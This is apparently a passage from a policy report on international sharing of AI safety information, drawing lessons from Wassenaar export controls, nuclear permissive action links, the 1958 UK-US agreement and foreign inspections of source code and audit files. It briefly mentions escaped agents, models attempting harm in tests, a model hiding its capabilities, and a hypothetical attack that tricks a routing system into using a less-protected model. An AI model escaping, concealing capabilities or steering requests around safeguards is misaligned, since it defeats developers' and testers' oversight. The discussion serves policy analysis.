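The next dispute began with an international agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, including Russia but not China, that coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on civilian technology with military uses. Its members, which numbered 41 in 2013, agree on lists of controlled items by consensus at a meeting each December. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides which licences to grant. The group can't force a member to adopt the lists or dictate its licensing decisions, so a company may need a licence in one member country for something it can export freely from another.

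During the Arab Spring, activists learned that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on them. Britain and France responded by persuading the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. To meet the definition, software had to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and it also had to extract data, change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

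Members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, such as the surveillance tools that the Italian company Hacking Team sold to governments, but not the intrusion software itself. They also controlled the technology for developing such software, which in export law includes technical information. The control on technology affected defenders too, because a researcher often has to write a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real.

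Suppose an engineer in Texas finds a flaw in German software and writes code that exploits it. If the code counts as technology for developing intrusion software, she needs a licence before she can send it to the company that made the software. Users stay vulnerable while she waits, and a criminal who finds the same flaw will ignore the licence requirement. Under the deemed-export rule, she might even need a licence to show the code to an Indian colleague in her office.

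Just Security warned early on that countries would struggle to write rules that covered spying tools but not information about vulnerabilities. The American draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), had this problem. It expressly covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities, as well as products for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its network and find the weak points. It required licences for every destination except Canada, and officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that could use a previously unknown flaw.

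The American draft went further than the Wassenaar text required. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, Britain's version of the control didn't affect vulnerability reporting, while the American one could be read to cover it. Much of the damage therefore came from how the United States carried out the agreement.

The bureau received almost 300 comments. It later summarised three main complaints in the Federal Register (2021): the draft described the wrong items and too many of them, it required licences for ordinary security work, and its control on technology could cripple research. The bureau dropped the draft. American negotiators failed to persuade the other members to narrow the text in 2016, but succeeded in December 2017.

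The 2017 text limited the control on tools to those for "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes a spying operation better than the old wording did. It also excluded products that only provide software updates, and exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised at the talks, announced the changes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed them because the old wording could also have stopped defenders from sharing the programs that criminals use to control networks of infected computers.

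The two exempt activities are defined simply enough for an engineer to apply the definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. Cyber incident response means giving the people responsible for dealing with an incident the information they need. The engineer in Texas can therefore send her code to the German company without a licence. She is less clearly protected if she sends it to a friend in Berlin who studies such flaws but has no part in fixing this one.

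The United States put the new text into force in January 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It added an exception that lets companies export the controlled tools to most countries without a licence, unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use them on a system without its owner's permission. The bureau expected 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. That estimate leaves out legal advice and any research that people abandon out of caution, but it suggests that most security work could continue.

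It is less clear that the control did much for the activists it was meant to protect. Hinck noted in 2018 that revelations had continued about European companies selling surveillance software to Middle Eastern dictators. Some of those sales may have happened before the control applied.

### What carries over to AI

A control on a hacking technique also restricts the people who repair the damage, because they need the same knowledge as the attacker. This applies to much of the evidence in an AI developer's safety protocol. A report of a jailbreak has to explain how to get past the safeguards, and the transcript of a cyber evaluation may contain working attack code. If an AI export control borrowed the 2017 exemptions, they would help in some cases but not others:

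| What crosses the border | Would the 2017 wording exempt it? |
|---|---|
| A developer sends a foreign software company attack code for a flaw that its model found | Yes, because the company has to fix the flaw |
| A developer tells a foreign agency how an escaped agent entered the agency's servers | Yes, because the agency has to deal with the incident |
| A developer and a foreign AI safety institute work out how to close a jailbreak | Probably, if the institute is helping to coordinate the repair |
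| A foreign institute tests a new model with no known flaw | Probably not, because there is no vulnerability to disclose yet |
| The EU's AI Office requests test results to check that a developer is obeying the law | Probably not, because the purpose is enforcement |

The last two rows cover most of what foreign governments have asked for, so an exemption for AI would have to cover finding flaws as well as fixing them. It could apply to any test that the developer has agreed to, much as the American exception for hacking tools depends on the system owner's permission. That would protect Britain's voluntary testing, but not testing that the AI Office uses its legal powers to carry out against a developer's wishes.

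The 2015 draft did little harm because the bureau asked for comments before it took effect, and security researchers could explain what was wrong with it. The June directive took effect the evening it arrived, and foreign testers needed a licence like everyone else. A government can't hold a public consultation in an emergency, but it can write an exemption for approved testers in advance. It could then cut off most foreign users within hours while keeping the testers most likely to find out how serious the problem is.

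Once someone had published encryption code, people abroad could copy it, and no government could take the copies back. A hosted AI model like Mythos runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can cut off access. The most common objection to the encryption controls was that foreigners would get the technology anyway. That objection is weaker for hosted models, but it still has some force because foreigners may be able to use a rival model that is nearly as good.

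Remote control also makes a ban harder on honest testers. In the 1990s, a cryptographer in Paris who couldn't import an American program could write a similar one, but a safety institute can't build its own copy of Mythos. A ban is therefore more likely to stop attackers than the 1990s controls were, but also more likely to stop outside evaluation completely.

Models with published weights are much closer to encryption code, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it. The written parts of a safety protocol, such as test methods and evaluation code, are also much closer. The reasoning in Bernstein's case would help an American researcher publish such code, but it would do less for a foreign institute that wants to use a hosted model, because logging in to a model isn't publishing. It is doubtful that the reasoning protects weights, because the court declined to decide whether it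 covered object code, the form of a program that computers run, and weights are even harder for people to read.

FREAK and Logjam are a warning about making separate versions for different groups of users. Giving foreigners an AI model with weaker safeguards would repeat the mistake, but selling them a less capable model wouldn't, because a model that is worse at hacking doesn't make its users less secure. A version made for trusted customers can also create the risk. An attacker who tricked Anthropic's system into sending requests to Mythos 5 instead of the better-protected Fable 5 would be doing roughly what FREAK did to web browsers.

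A developer could fix that fault on its own servers, probably within days. The export keys lasted so long because millions of website owners had to remove them, and many didn't know the keys were there.

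## Earlier sharing of nuclear safety technology

American officials limited encryption exports because they feared that foreigners would become too secure, but they sometimes wanted a rival's nuclear weapons to be more secure. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about a new kind of lock that prevented unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Yet it later refused similar help to China and Pakistan, and in 1946 it had cut off even Britain from most of its nuclear secrets.

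### How the locks work

A permissive action link, or PAL, keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The United States developed it for its own weapons in Europe. Around 1960 an American inspection team visited bases where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs. At a German airfield, the young American sentry told the team he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

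In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. His order and the advice behind it are in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

- stop a single disturbed person
- meet the legal and political requirement of American control
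- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or battle
- make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

Wiesner thought the available locks would protect well against a disturbed individual and would deter troops. The locks could not fully protect a stolen weapon unless engineers found a way to make it destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

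These early locks were simple. Most bombs and the longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. Some other bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner expected the work to take until August 1964.

An early switch had 10,000 possible four-digit codes. A thief who tried one every ten seconds would find the right one within 28 hours. Later models took six digits and stopped working after too many wrong attempts. If a model allowed ten attempts, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. A thief could also try to wire around the lock, so designers buried later versions deep inside the weapon and made the weapon disable itself if anyone interfered. From then on, it was hard to explain the lock fully without explaining parts of the weapon too.

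Inventing a lock didn't ensure that the armed forces used it. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discovered that many of the smaller American nuclear weapons still had no lock. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, but the Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman. A government that gave a rival a lock would have even more trouble learning how the rival used it.

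### Why Washington told Moscow

A Soviet missile fired without orders could have killed as many Americans as one fired on orders. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an unauthorised launch in each country was 1 in 1,000 a year, and that locks cut it to 1 in 10,000. Without locks, the combined risk would be about 2 in 1,000 a year. If only the United States fitted them, the combined risk would fall by less than half, to 1.1 in 1,000. If both countries did, it would fall to 0.2 in 1,000.

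In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke publicly about the locks on American nuclear weapons at the University of Michigan. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to know that the locks existed and what they were for, but they did not hand over the designs. By some accounts, Washington made a further offer of the technology in 1971, and the Soviet Union developed a similar system. It is unclear how much American help contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep generals from launching missiles without orders.

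### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain why the United States did not help every nuclear-armed country get locks for its nuclear weapons, even though a rival's locks could make everyone safer.

One possible explanation is that a president who helps an enemy keep its nuclear weapons safe gives opponents at home an easy line of attack and may upset allies. Another is proliferation risk, since the help could teach a country to build better weapons or could spread to others. Ding argues that these explanations leave out how engineers pass on a technology.

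In Ding's account, that depends on how complex the technology is. Once Soviet engineers heard about a switch that needs a code, they could design their own. They would have found it much harder to build an advanced lock into a warhead without making the warhead unreliable. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, so specialists have to discuss particular problems and often work side by side. Both sides then risk revealing secrets. They are unlikely to start unless they trust one another to respect agreed limits, and that trust usually comes from earlier work on less sensitive subjects.

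The theory therefore predicts that a government can share a simple safety device with almost anyone, but can share a complex one only where scientists already have good relations. Ding tests this prediction against American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan.

| Country and period | Help under consideration | Earlier ties between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
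| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a simple lock | Very few | The United States disclosed it |
| Russia, 1990s | Joint work on the safety and security of warheads | Several years of contact, including at test sites | The two countries worked together |
| China, 1990s | Information for developing its own PALs | Visits, mostly about basic science | The United States refused |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | PALs | Weak | The United States gave other equipment and training |

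The Soviet case is the best evidence that political cost is not a complete explanation. US-Soviet relations had rarely been worse than in late 1962, yet American officials still talked about the locks. But the case can't show whether Ding's theory is a better explanation than proliferation risk, because the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs and a general description of a lock would not have helped it build better ones.

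In the Russian case, the ties came before the sensitive work, as Ding's theory predicts. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. From 1994 to 2005, specialists from both countries' laboratories worked through the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. But the end of the Cold War is an alternative explanation. It made cooperation politically easier, and the disorder in Russia made Americans more afraid that someone would steal a weapon.

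The Chinese case is harder for Ding's theory to explain. China asked for information about permissive action links (PALs) in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it thought answering would reveal too much about American weapon design. This refusal fits the proliferation explanation almost perfectly. A supporter of Ding could reply that scientists who trusted one another might have found a safer way to help.

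*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), however, describes contacts between Chinese and American scientists going back to the 1970s. Between 1972 and 1977, about five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction. In July 1978, Los Alamos received a Chinese group that included Yang Fujia, who had worked in the same Copenhagen research group as one of the laboratory's physicists in 1964. Yang became the main link between Los Alamos and China's weapons programme.

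Early the next year Agnew had dinner in Washington with the Chinese physicist K.C. Wang, without knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. After Agnew left Los Alamos, Yang arranged for him to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, making him the first Westerner to do so. He took home pieces of rock to help his old laboratory study how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion. Even a friendly visit could therefore help one country study the other's weapons.

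Since these contacts existed well before the refusal, Ding needs to specify what kind of contact counts. Otherwise, a supporter could explain every refusal by saying that the scientists weren't close enough, and no case could prove the theory wrong. A better test would use a measure available before the decision, such as how many years weapons specialists had worked together at each other's sites. Russia would score well above China, because American and Chinese weapons laboratories began their formal exchange only in 1994.

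That exchange ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Cooperation can therefore become too politically damaging to continue, even after scientists have begun to trust one another. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, disputes that China succeeded mainly by imitation and theft. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before scientific exchanges with the United States resumed, so it could build both without them. These dates do not show what China learned afterwards.

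After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get a Pakistani nuclear weapon. They considered sharing PALs with Pakistan but decided that the law didn't allow it. Pakistani officials feared that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch". By 2007 the United States had instead spent about $100 million on assistance such as helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. The kill-switch fear supports Ding's point about trust, but the legal obstacle could have stopped the transfer by itself.

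American help to France in the early 1970s shows how specialists can pass on tacit knowledge without handing over a design. French scientists described their work on locks, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. This "negative guidance" got around legal limits on what the Americans could disclose. The case fits Ding's account of how complex help works, but France was an ally, so all three explanations predict that France would get help.

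A successful transfer of an advanced lock between countries whose scientists had hardly met would be strong evidence against Ding's theory. The theory would also be weaker if records showed that American officials trusted Chinese specialists enough to work with them on locks but refused because voters would object. The known cases support a modest version of the theory, in which trust makes complex help practical but a government may still refuse it for other reasons. With so few cases, all of them American decisions, it is difficult to say which reason matters most.

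### How Britain lost access and got it back

Britain had its own bomb project before it joined the American one under a 1943 agreement. The next year, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep cooperating after the war. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the 1944 agreement did not bind his successors. When a British representative raised it that June, the Americans couldn't find their copy.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act, ended technical cooperation by forbidding Americans to pass "restricted data" about nuclear weapons even to allies. Penalties could include death. While Congress was debating the bill, police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, for spying. A 1948 agreement allowed limited exchange, but Britain had to develop its weapons largely alone.

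Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In October 1957, the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which convinced many Americans that they could no longer take their technical lead for granted. President Eisenhower already disliked the McMahon Act and asked Congress to amend it. In 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapons data with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own, and only Britain qualified.

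The restriction limited the damage if a secret leaked, because the ally already knew much of it. But it also gave other allies a reason to build nuclear weapons, since a country without them could not qualify for the shared technology.

The talks also gave Britain a reason to hide a safety failure. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale in northern England. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared that the fire would make British experts look incompetent just as he was asking Washington to share its secrets, so he had extra copies of the accident report destroyed. In July 2026, by contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of the harm that models had attempted during its tests.

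Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amended law. That August, the Americans described nine weapon designs and the British described seven. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that a meeting in September saved Britain two years of work. American officials also found some British designs useful, though they had expected to give more than they received.

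The *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) lets each country share information only if it decides that doing so will help its own security and will not create an "unreasonable risk" to it. The recipient may use the information only for defence plans in both countries' interests, unless the two countries agree on a civil use. The recipient must keep its security standards at least as high as they were when the agreement began. The country providing the information can specify which kinds of people may see it.

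Neither country may pass the other's classified information to a third country or an international organisation without permission, unless the country that provided it has said that it already gave the same information to that recipient. A similar rule for AI would reassure an American developer that Britain wouldn't pass the developer's test results to the EU or Australia. But Australia would then depend on American permission to see those results, even if British testers had found a danger to Australians.

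The agreement made the exchange difficult to end suddenly. During the first ten years, neither country could end it alone. After that, either could do so only at the end of a five-year period, with a year's notice. In September 2026, by contrast, the White House could interrupt British testing of new AI models with a request to two companies. But the 1958 text lets each government decide what is too risky to share, so under an AI treaty with the same wording, Washington could still withhold a particular model without breaking it.

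Regaining access also made Britain dependent on the United States. It came to rely on American missiles and tested its weapons underground in Nevada for thirty years, until President George H. W. Bush halted the tests in October 1992.

### Objections to making a rival's weapons safer

Locks may encourage a country to disperse its weapons, as happened to some extent in the United States. The US armed forces first resisted PALs because a lock might fail or the code might not arrive in time. They came to accept PALs partly because they could then disperse weapons more widely in a crisis without losing control of them.

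More weapons in the field don't necessarily mean more danger. If a lock cuts each weapon's chance of unauthorised use by 90%, a country would have to put ten times as many in exposed places to cancel the benefit. But more weapons can increase dangers that locks don't prevent, such as an aircraft crash that scatters radioactive material. Whether locks make a country safer overall therefore depends on how it changes its behaviour after fitting them.

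Critics can also argue that safety assistance rewards a country for having nuclear weapons and encourages it to keep them. This objection is weaker when the country already has an arsenal. Few governments would give up their weapons because they lacked a good lock, so withholding help would do little to bring about disarmament and would leave the weapons easier to misuse. The objection is stronger for a country that hasn't built its weapons yet, since an offer of help might remove one of its reasons to hesitate.

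The danger of revealing a weapon's design is harder to dismiss, because advanced locks are so closely tied to the weapons they protect. In exchanges with Russia and China, specialists reduced this danger by agreeing on security rules beforehand and discussing procedures and general techniques more than particular designs. The United States helped Pakistan protect the buildings and the people guarding them instead of changing the weapons. These methods reveal less, but none would have given Chinese engineers everything they needed to build an advanced American lock.

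Explaining how a lock works might also help someone defeat it. A lock that depends on a secret design is therefore risky to share, and probably risky to rely on at all. Designers of the later PALs tried to make this secrecy unnecessary. By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off a weapon fitted with one without its code.

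### Where the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer has a similar reason to want its rivals' agents contained. Some AI safety ideas are also as simple as an early PAL. A company that has learned to disconnect a test environment from the internet can explain the precaution in a paragraph. Teaching a rival's engineers to notice when a model is hiding what it can do would probably take much longer and require both companies to discuss their models in detail.

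RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL case to argue that the United States may sometimes want to make its competitors safer. It warns that technical help could advance Chinese AI and suggests that risk-management procedures or incident reporting may be safer subjects. This advice fits the Soviet case, in which a general description was enough, but it fits Ding's theory less well, because engineers who never work together on technical problems may not build the trust they would need to share something complex later. They could start with models that both countries already publish, since examining those reveals few new secrets.

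Unofficial contacts can keep some relationships alive when governments stop cooperating. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but official cooperation on the subject has since lapsed, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme in which Stanford worked with Chinese nuclear specialists from 2014 to 2020 on security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The programme grew out of long relationships between scientists. Such relationships will be harder to build in AI if the Chinese authorities keep advising leading AI researchers not to visit the United States.

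### Where the comparison fails

Private companies own most of the knowledge about frontier models. In 1958 the American and British governments could promise to exchange weapon designs because they controlled the designs. The American government can't promise Anthropic's internal test results unless the company agrees or the law compels it. But under the 1958 agreement, the American government also authorised a private company to sell Britain a submarine reactor, which Westinghouse supplied. A government could similarly authorise an AI developer to share safety information with named foreign institutes, but the developer would still have to be willing.

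AI also changes too quickly for the 1958 timetable. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow nearly sixfold during a one-year notice period. An AI agreement that listed particular models or tests would soon be out of date. It would work better if it named the people entitled to information and let them update the list of what they share.

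AI safety methods are mostly software and written procedures. A foreign institute can copy an evaluation in seconds and run it without building anything, so help with AI safety may require less tacit knowledge than help with an advanced permissive action link (PAL) did. Institutes may still need to work together to understand why the same code gives them different results.

Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI than in a nuclear weapon. A PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army. Sharing some AI safety research therefore carries a greater risk of strengthening a rival than sharing the locks did.

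No AI safeguard yet protects a stolen model as well as an advanced PAL protects a stolen bomb. In 1962, Wiesner ranked seizure as the hardest problem, and engineers later dealt with it by making the weapon disable itself. A thief can copy a stolen model's weights, so if an attempt to remove the safeguards ruins one copy, he can try again with another.

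## Earlier inspections of foreign source code and audit files

The closest precedents for a government that wants to examine another country's AI models and test records are earlier inspections of source code and attempts to see audit files. Software companies have let foreign governments read their source code, the text their programmers write, since the 1990s, even though a stolen copy can't be taken back, as with a model's weights. These governments usually read the code in rooms where nobody can make a copy. The United States spent almost twenty years trying to see the files of the accountants who audit Chinese companies.

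### Russia's reviews of Western software

Russian authorities could demand to read the source code of foreign firewalls, antivirus programs and encryption products before approving them for sale. They said they wanted to find backdoors that foreign spies might have hidden. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) found that the requests had increased since 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. FSTEC, a Russian defence agency that counters cyber-espionage, reviewed the code of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, then carried out 28 reviews in three years.

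The FSB, Russia's security service, also made such demands. The US government accused the FSB of taking part in the 2014 hack of 500 million Yahoo accounts, which the FSB denied. An agency that decided whether a security product was safe might therefore also want to break into it.

A company that refused a review could wait indefinitely for approval or lose it, in an information technology market worth about $18.4 billion a year. Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and McAfee allowed reviews. To try to limit the danger, SAP held them in its own secure building in Germany, and McAfee held them at its premises in the United States. Cisco checked its code for exploitable flaws before showing small parts of it.

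Russian testing companies did much of the source code inspection. One of them, Echelon, said its engineers worked in laboratories that the software companies controlled, where nobody could alter or transfer code. But Echelon also did business with Russia's military, and its website displayed medals from the defence ministry. Symantec, an American security company, decided that the laboratory testing its products wasn't independent enough and stopped cooperating. It lost the right to sell some of its business products in Russia and did little business there afterwards.

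None of the American officials who spoke to Reuters could name a hack that a review had made possible. That is weak reassurance, because victims rarely learn how an attacker first found a flaw. Holding reviews in a room where code can't be copied protects the product from piracy, but an engineer can still remember a flaw and describe it after leaving.

The reviews also affected customers who had no say in them. Later in 2017, journalists found that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let Echelon review ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect intrusions. That year, McAfee stopped letting foreign governments read its code. American officials had warned companies about the reviews but couldn't forbid them unless the software had restricted military uses or the review broke sanctions. In 2018, Congress required companies that supply the Defense Department to disclose such reviews, which let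 the department avoid products that a hostile government had studied.

### Microsoft's viewing centres

In 2003, before governments forced it to, Microsoft started a programme that let approved governments, including Russia's and China's, examine the source code of Windows. Some governments were considering Linux, a rival system whose code anyone can read, so Microsoft stood to lose large customers if it kept Windows closed.

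After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, Microsoft also opened what it calls Transparency Centers. The first was at its headquarters near Seattle, and others followed in Brussels, Singapore, Beijing and Brasília. Officials from a participating government can read and analyse the code there, but Microsoft controls the room, the computers and the tools, and the officials can't take a copy home.

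The amount of code limits what a visitor can learn. Common estimates put Windows at around 50 million lines. Someone who read 10,000 lines a day would need 5,000 working days, or more than twenty years, and Microsoft would have changed much of the code by then. Visitors have to concentrate on a few important parts, such as encryption, and trust the company about the rest.

The centres probably helped Microsoft keep government customers, but Russia and China both kept trying to replace Windows in government offices. A government may be satisfied that the current code has no backdoor and still worry that a foreign company could later change it or stop supplying it.

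### Britain's centre for Huawei's code

Britain got much deeper access to the products of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. According to Fortune (2019), Huawei agreed in 2010 to set up a laboratory where its employees would help GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, examine its equipment and software closely. Huawei wanted to sell to British phone companies, and the government wanted to manage the risk of having Chinese equipment in networks the country depends on. Huawei later opened laboratories in Germany and Belgium, but those gave access only to network operators.

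The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, near Oxford, that November. Huawei paid for it, Capacity Media reported, and a Huawei subsidiary owned it. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes how Britain kept the company from controlling the findings. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers and could do their core work only inside the centre's secure rooms. The NCSC, GCHQ's cybersecurity arm, approved each year's list of products to examine, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked annually that the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters.

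Even with these protections, Huawei, as the centre's owner, could still hinder its work. In 2020, six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested from Huawei arrived after the agreed deadline. The managing director's written authority over budgets and hiring expired that December, and Huawei renewed it late. A contractual dispute also limited the NCSC's choice of products. The board thought the late deliveries had done no harm, but it insisted that no contract should restrict what the NCSC could examine.

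Huawei paid for the centre, but the centre still produced findings that badly embarrassed the company. In 2019 its oversight board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security, though it didn't believe the Chinese state had caused them, according to Skadden (2019), an American law firm. The South China Morning Post reported that the board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The equipment wasn't safe just because Beijing hadn't caused the defects, since a careless error can be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor. The board's 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest.

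Inspectors also had trouble showing that the code they read was the code in the equipment. To check this, an inspector translates the source code into the form computers run and compares the result with the software in the product. Any difference needs an innocent explanation, such as a different date stamp. Huawei's development process was so complicated that this test often failed. In an early examination of four products, the centre and Huawei's engineers managed to repeatedly build the version customers received for one of them. During 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds that passed, and it promised to extend this to all its network products sold in Britain.

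AI testers have a similar problem because a developer can supply a special version of a model. Good results from that version are weak evidence about the one customers use unless the tester can establish how the two differ. Nvidia had the reverse problem in 2025, when China asked it to show that its chips had no backdoor.

Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had repaired or replaced 17% of the circuit boards that relied on an outdated operating system, and they dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to fix. Yet the HCSEC Oversight Board found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year. Inspection was good at finding particular flaws and getting them repaired, but after ten years of it Huawei was still introducing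 new ones.

American sanctions did more to weaken the arrangement than any Chinese obstruction. In May 2019 the United States restricted exports of American technology to Huawei's British business, including the centre, which slowed the inspectors' work. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company outside the sanctions in November 2020. But in May 2020 the United States had already tightened its rules on chips made with American technology, and the NCSC feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some Huawei products. That July, Britain decided to stop its phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and to make them remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

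### Trade agreements that forbid demands for source code

Western technology companies wanted governments to ban compulsory disclosure of the kind Russia practised, and they got such bans into several trade agreements. Under the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement in force since 2018, members may not demand access to source code from another member's companies as a condition of importing, selling or using their software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

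The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, contains a broader ban on demands for source code. The ban is not limited to mass-market software, and it also protects any algorithm "expressed in that source code". But the agreement lets a regulator or court order a company to provide code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

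If Canada required every AI developer to hand over its source code before offering a model there, an American developer could object that this broke the agreement. But if a Canadian regulator suspected that one model had leaked patients' records, it could order the developer to show the relevant code. Lawyers could argue either way about a routine inspection of every new model, because the exception covers inspections but requires them to be specific.

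The ban wouldn't stop Canada from asking for evaluation results, incident reports or access to the model through an interface, since none of these is source code. It's less clear whether the ban covers model weights. Nobody writes them, so they probably don't count as source code, but a developer could argue that they contain a protected algorithm. Both agreements also allow a government to take measures it considers necessary for its essential security.

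Many governments that want information about American models have made no such promise to the United States. The United States never joined the CPTPP, so OpenAI can't use that agreement against Australia, which is a member. Australia's 2004 trade agreement with the United States doesn't mention source code. The EU belongs to neither of the agreements with these bans, so they don't limit the European Commission's power to demand an American developer's code.

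In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for a similar ban in World Trade Organization talks on electronic commerce. It also dropped support for proposals to protect cross-border data flows and limit rules on where companies store data. The US trade representative's office said Congress needed room to decide how to regulate technology companies. Business groups complained that the withdrawal would help governments that wanted to extract American technology. Consumer and labour groups welcomed it because they feared the bans would keep regulators from examining harmful algorithms.

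The bans can do both, depending on how broad their exceptions are. An exception for specific investigations protects a regulator that already suspects something, but it helps less when the regulator needs to see the code to form a suspicion. That would seriously limit pre-release testing of AI.

The text of the trade organisation's agreement that negotiators published in July 2024 did not ban source-code demands, and the United States didn't support it. The Trump administration has since sought promises from individual countries not to make such demands. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement that barred it from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. Washington can therefore use a trade agreement to stop a smaller country from making the kind of demand that the EU can make of American developers.

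### The dispute over Chinese audit files

Companies that sell shares in New York have to publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor examined and why it accepted the company's figures. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years China refused to give it full access.

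Chinese authorities argued that the audit papers could contain state secrets, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) recounts the attempts to gain access despite this objection. China's securities regulator limited access further in 2009 on national-security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and started a trial inspection in 2016, but the American board found the access insufficient and the trial failed. Chinese companies continued to sell shares to Americans throughout this period.

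Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to ban trading in a company's shares if China prevented inspection of its auditor for three years in a row. Trading bans could have begun in 2024. About 200 Chinese companies, together worth some $1.3 trillion, had shares on American exchanges.

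On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Neither side published it, reportedly at China's request, and their public descriptions differed. The Americans said they had sole discretion to choose audits, while the Chinese regulator spoke of "thorough communications" when planning them. American officials said they would have direct access to witnesses, while the Chinese said their own officials would take part in interviews.

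Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) describes a compromise under which China couldn't withhold or redact anything in an audit file. U.S. inspectors would read restricted material, such as personal data, on a "view only" basis. The Chinese regulator would pass along the documents they requested, so Beijing would know exactly what they had received. China could therefore say it still controlled its data, while the inspectors saw the whole file.

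Because the descriptions differed, the inspections mattered more than the text. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the board sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks from September. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had previously closed to them, including audits of large state-owned companies. To test whether China would send documents, they requested one batch halfway through the visit and another at the end. China met both deadlines. In December the board ruled that it had complete access, which ended the immediate threat to the companies' listings.

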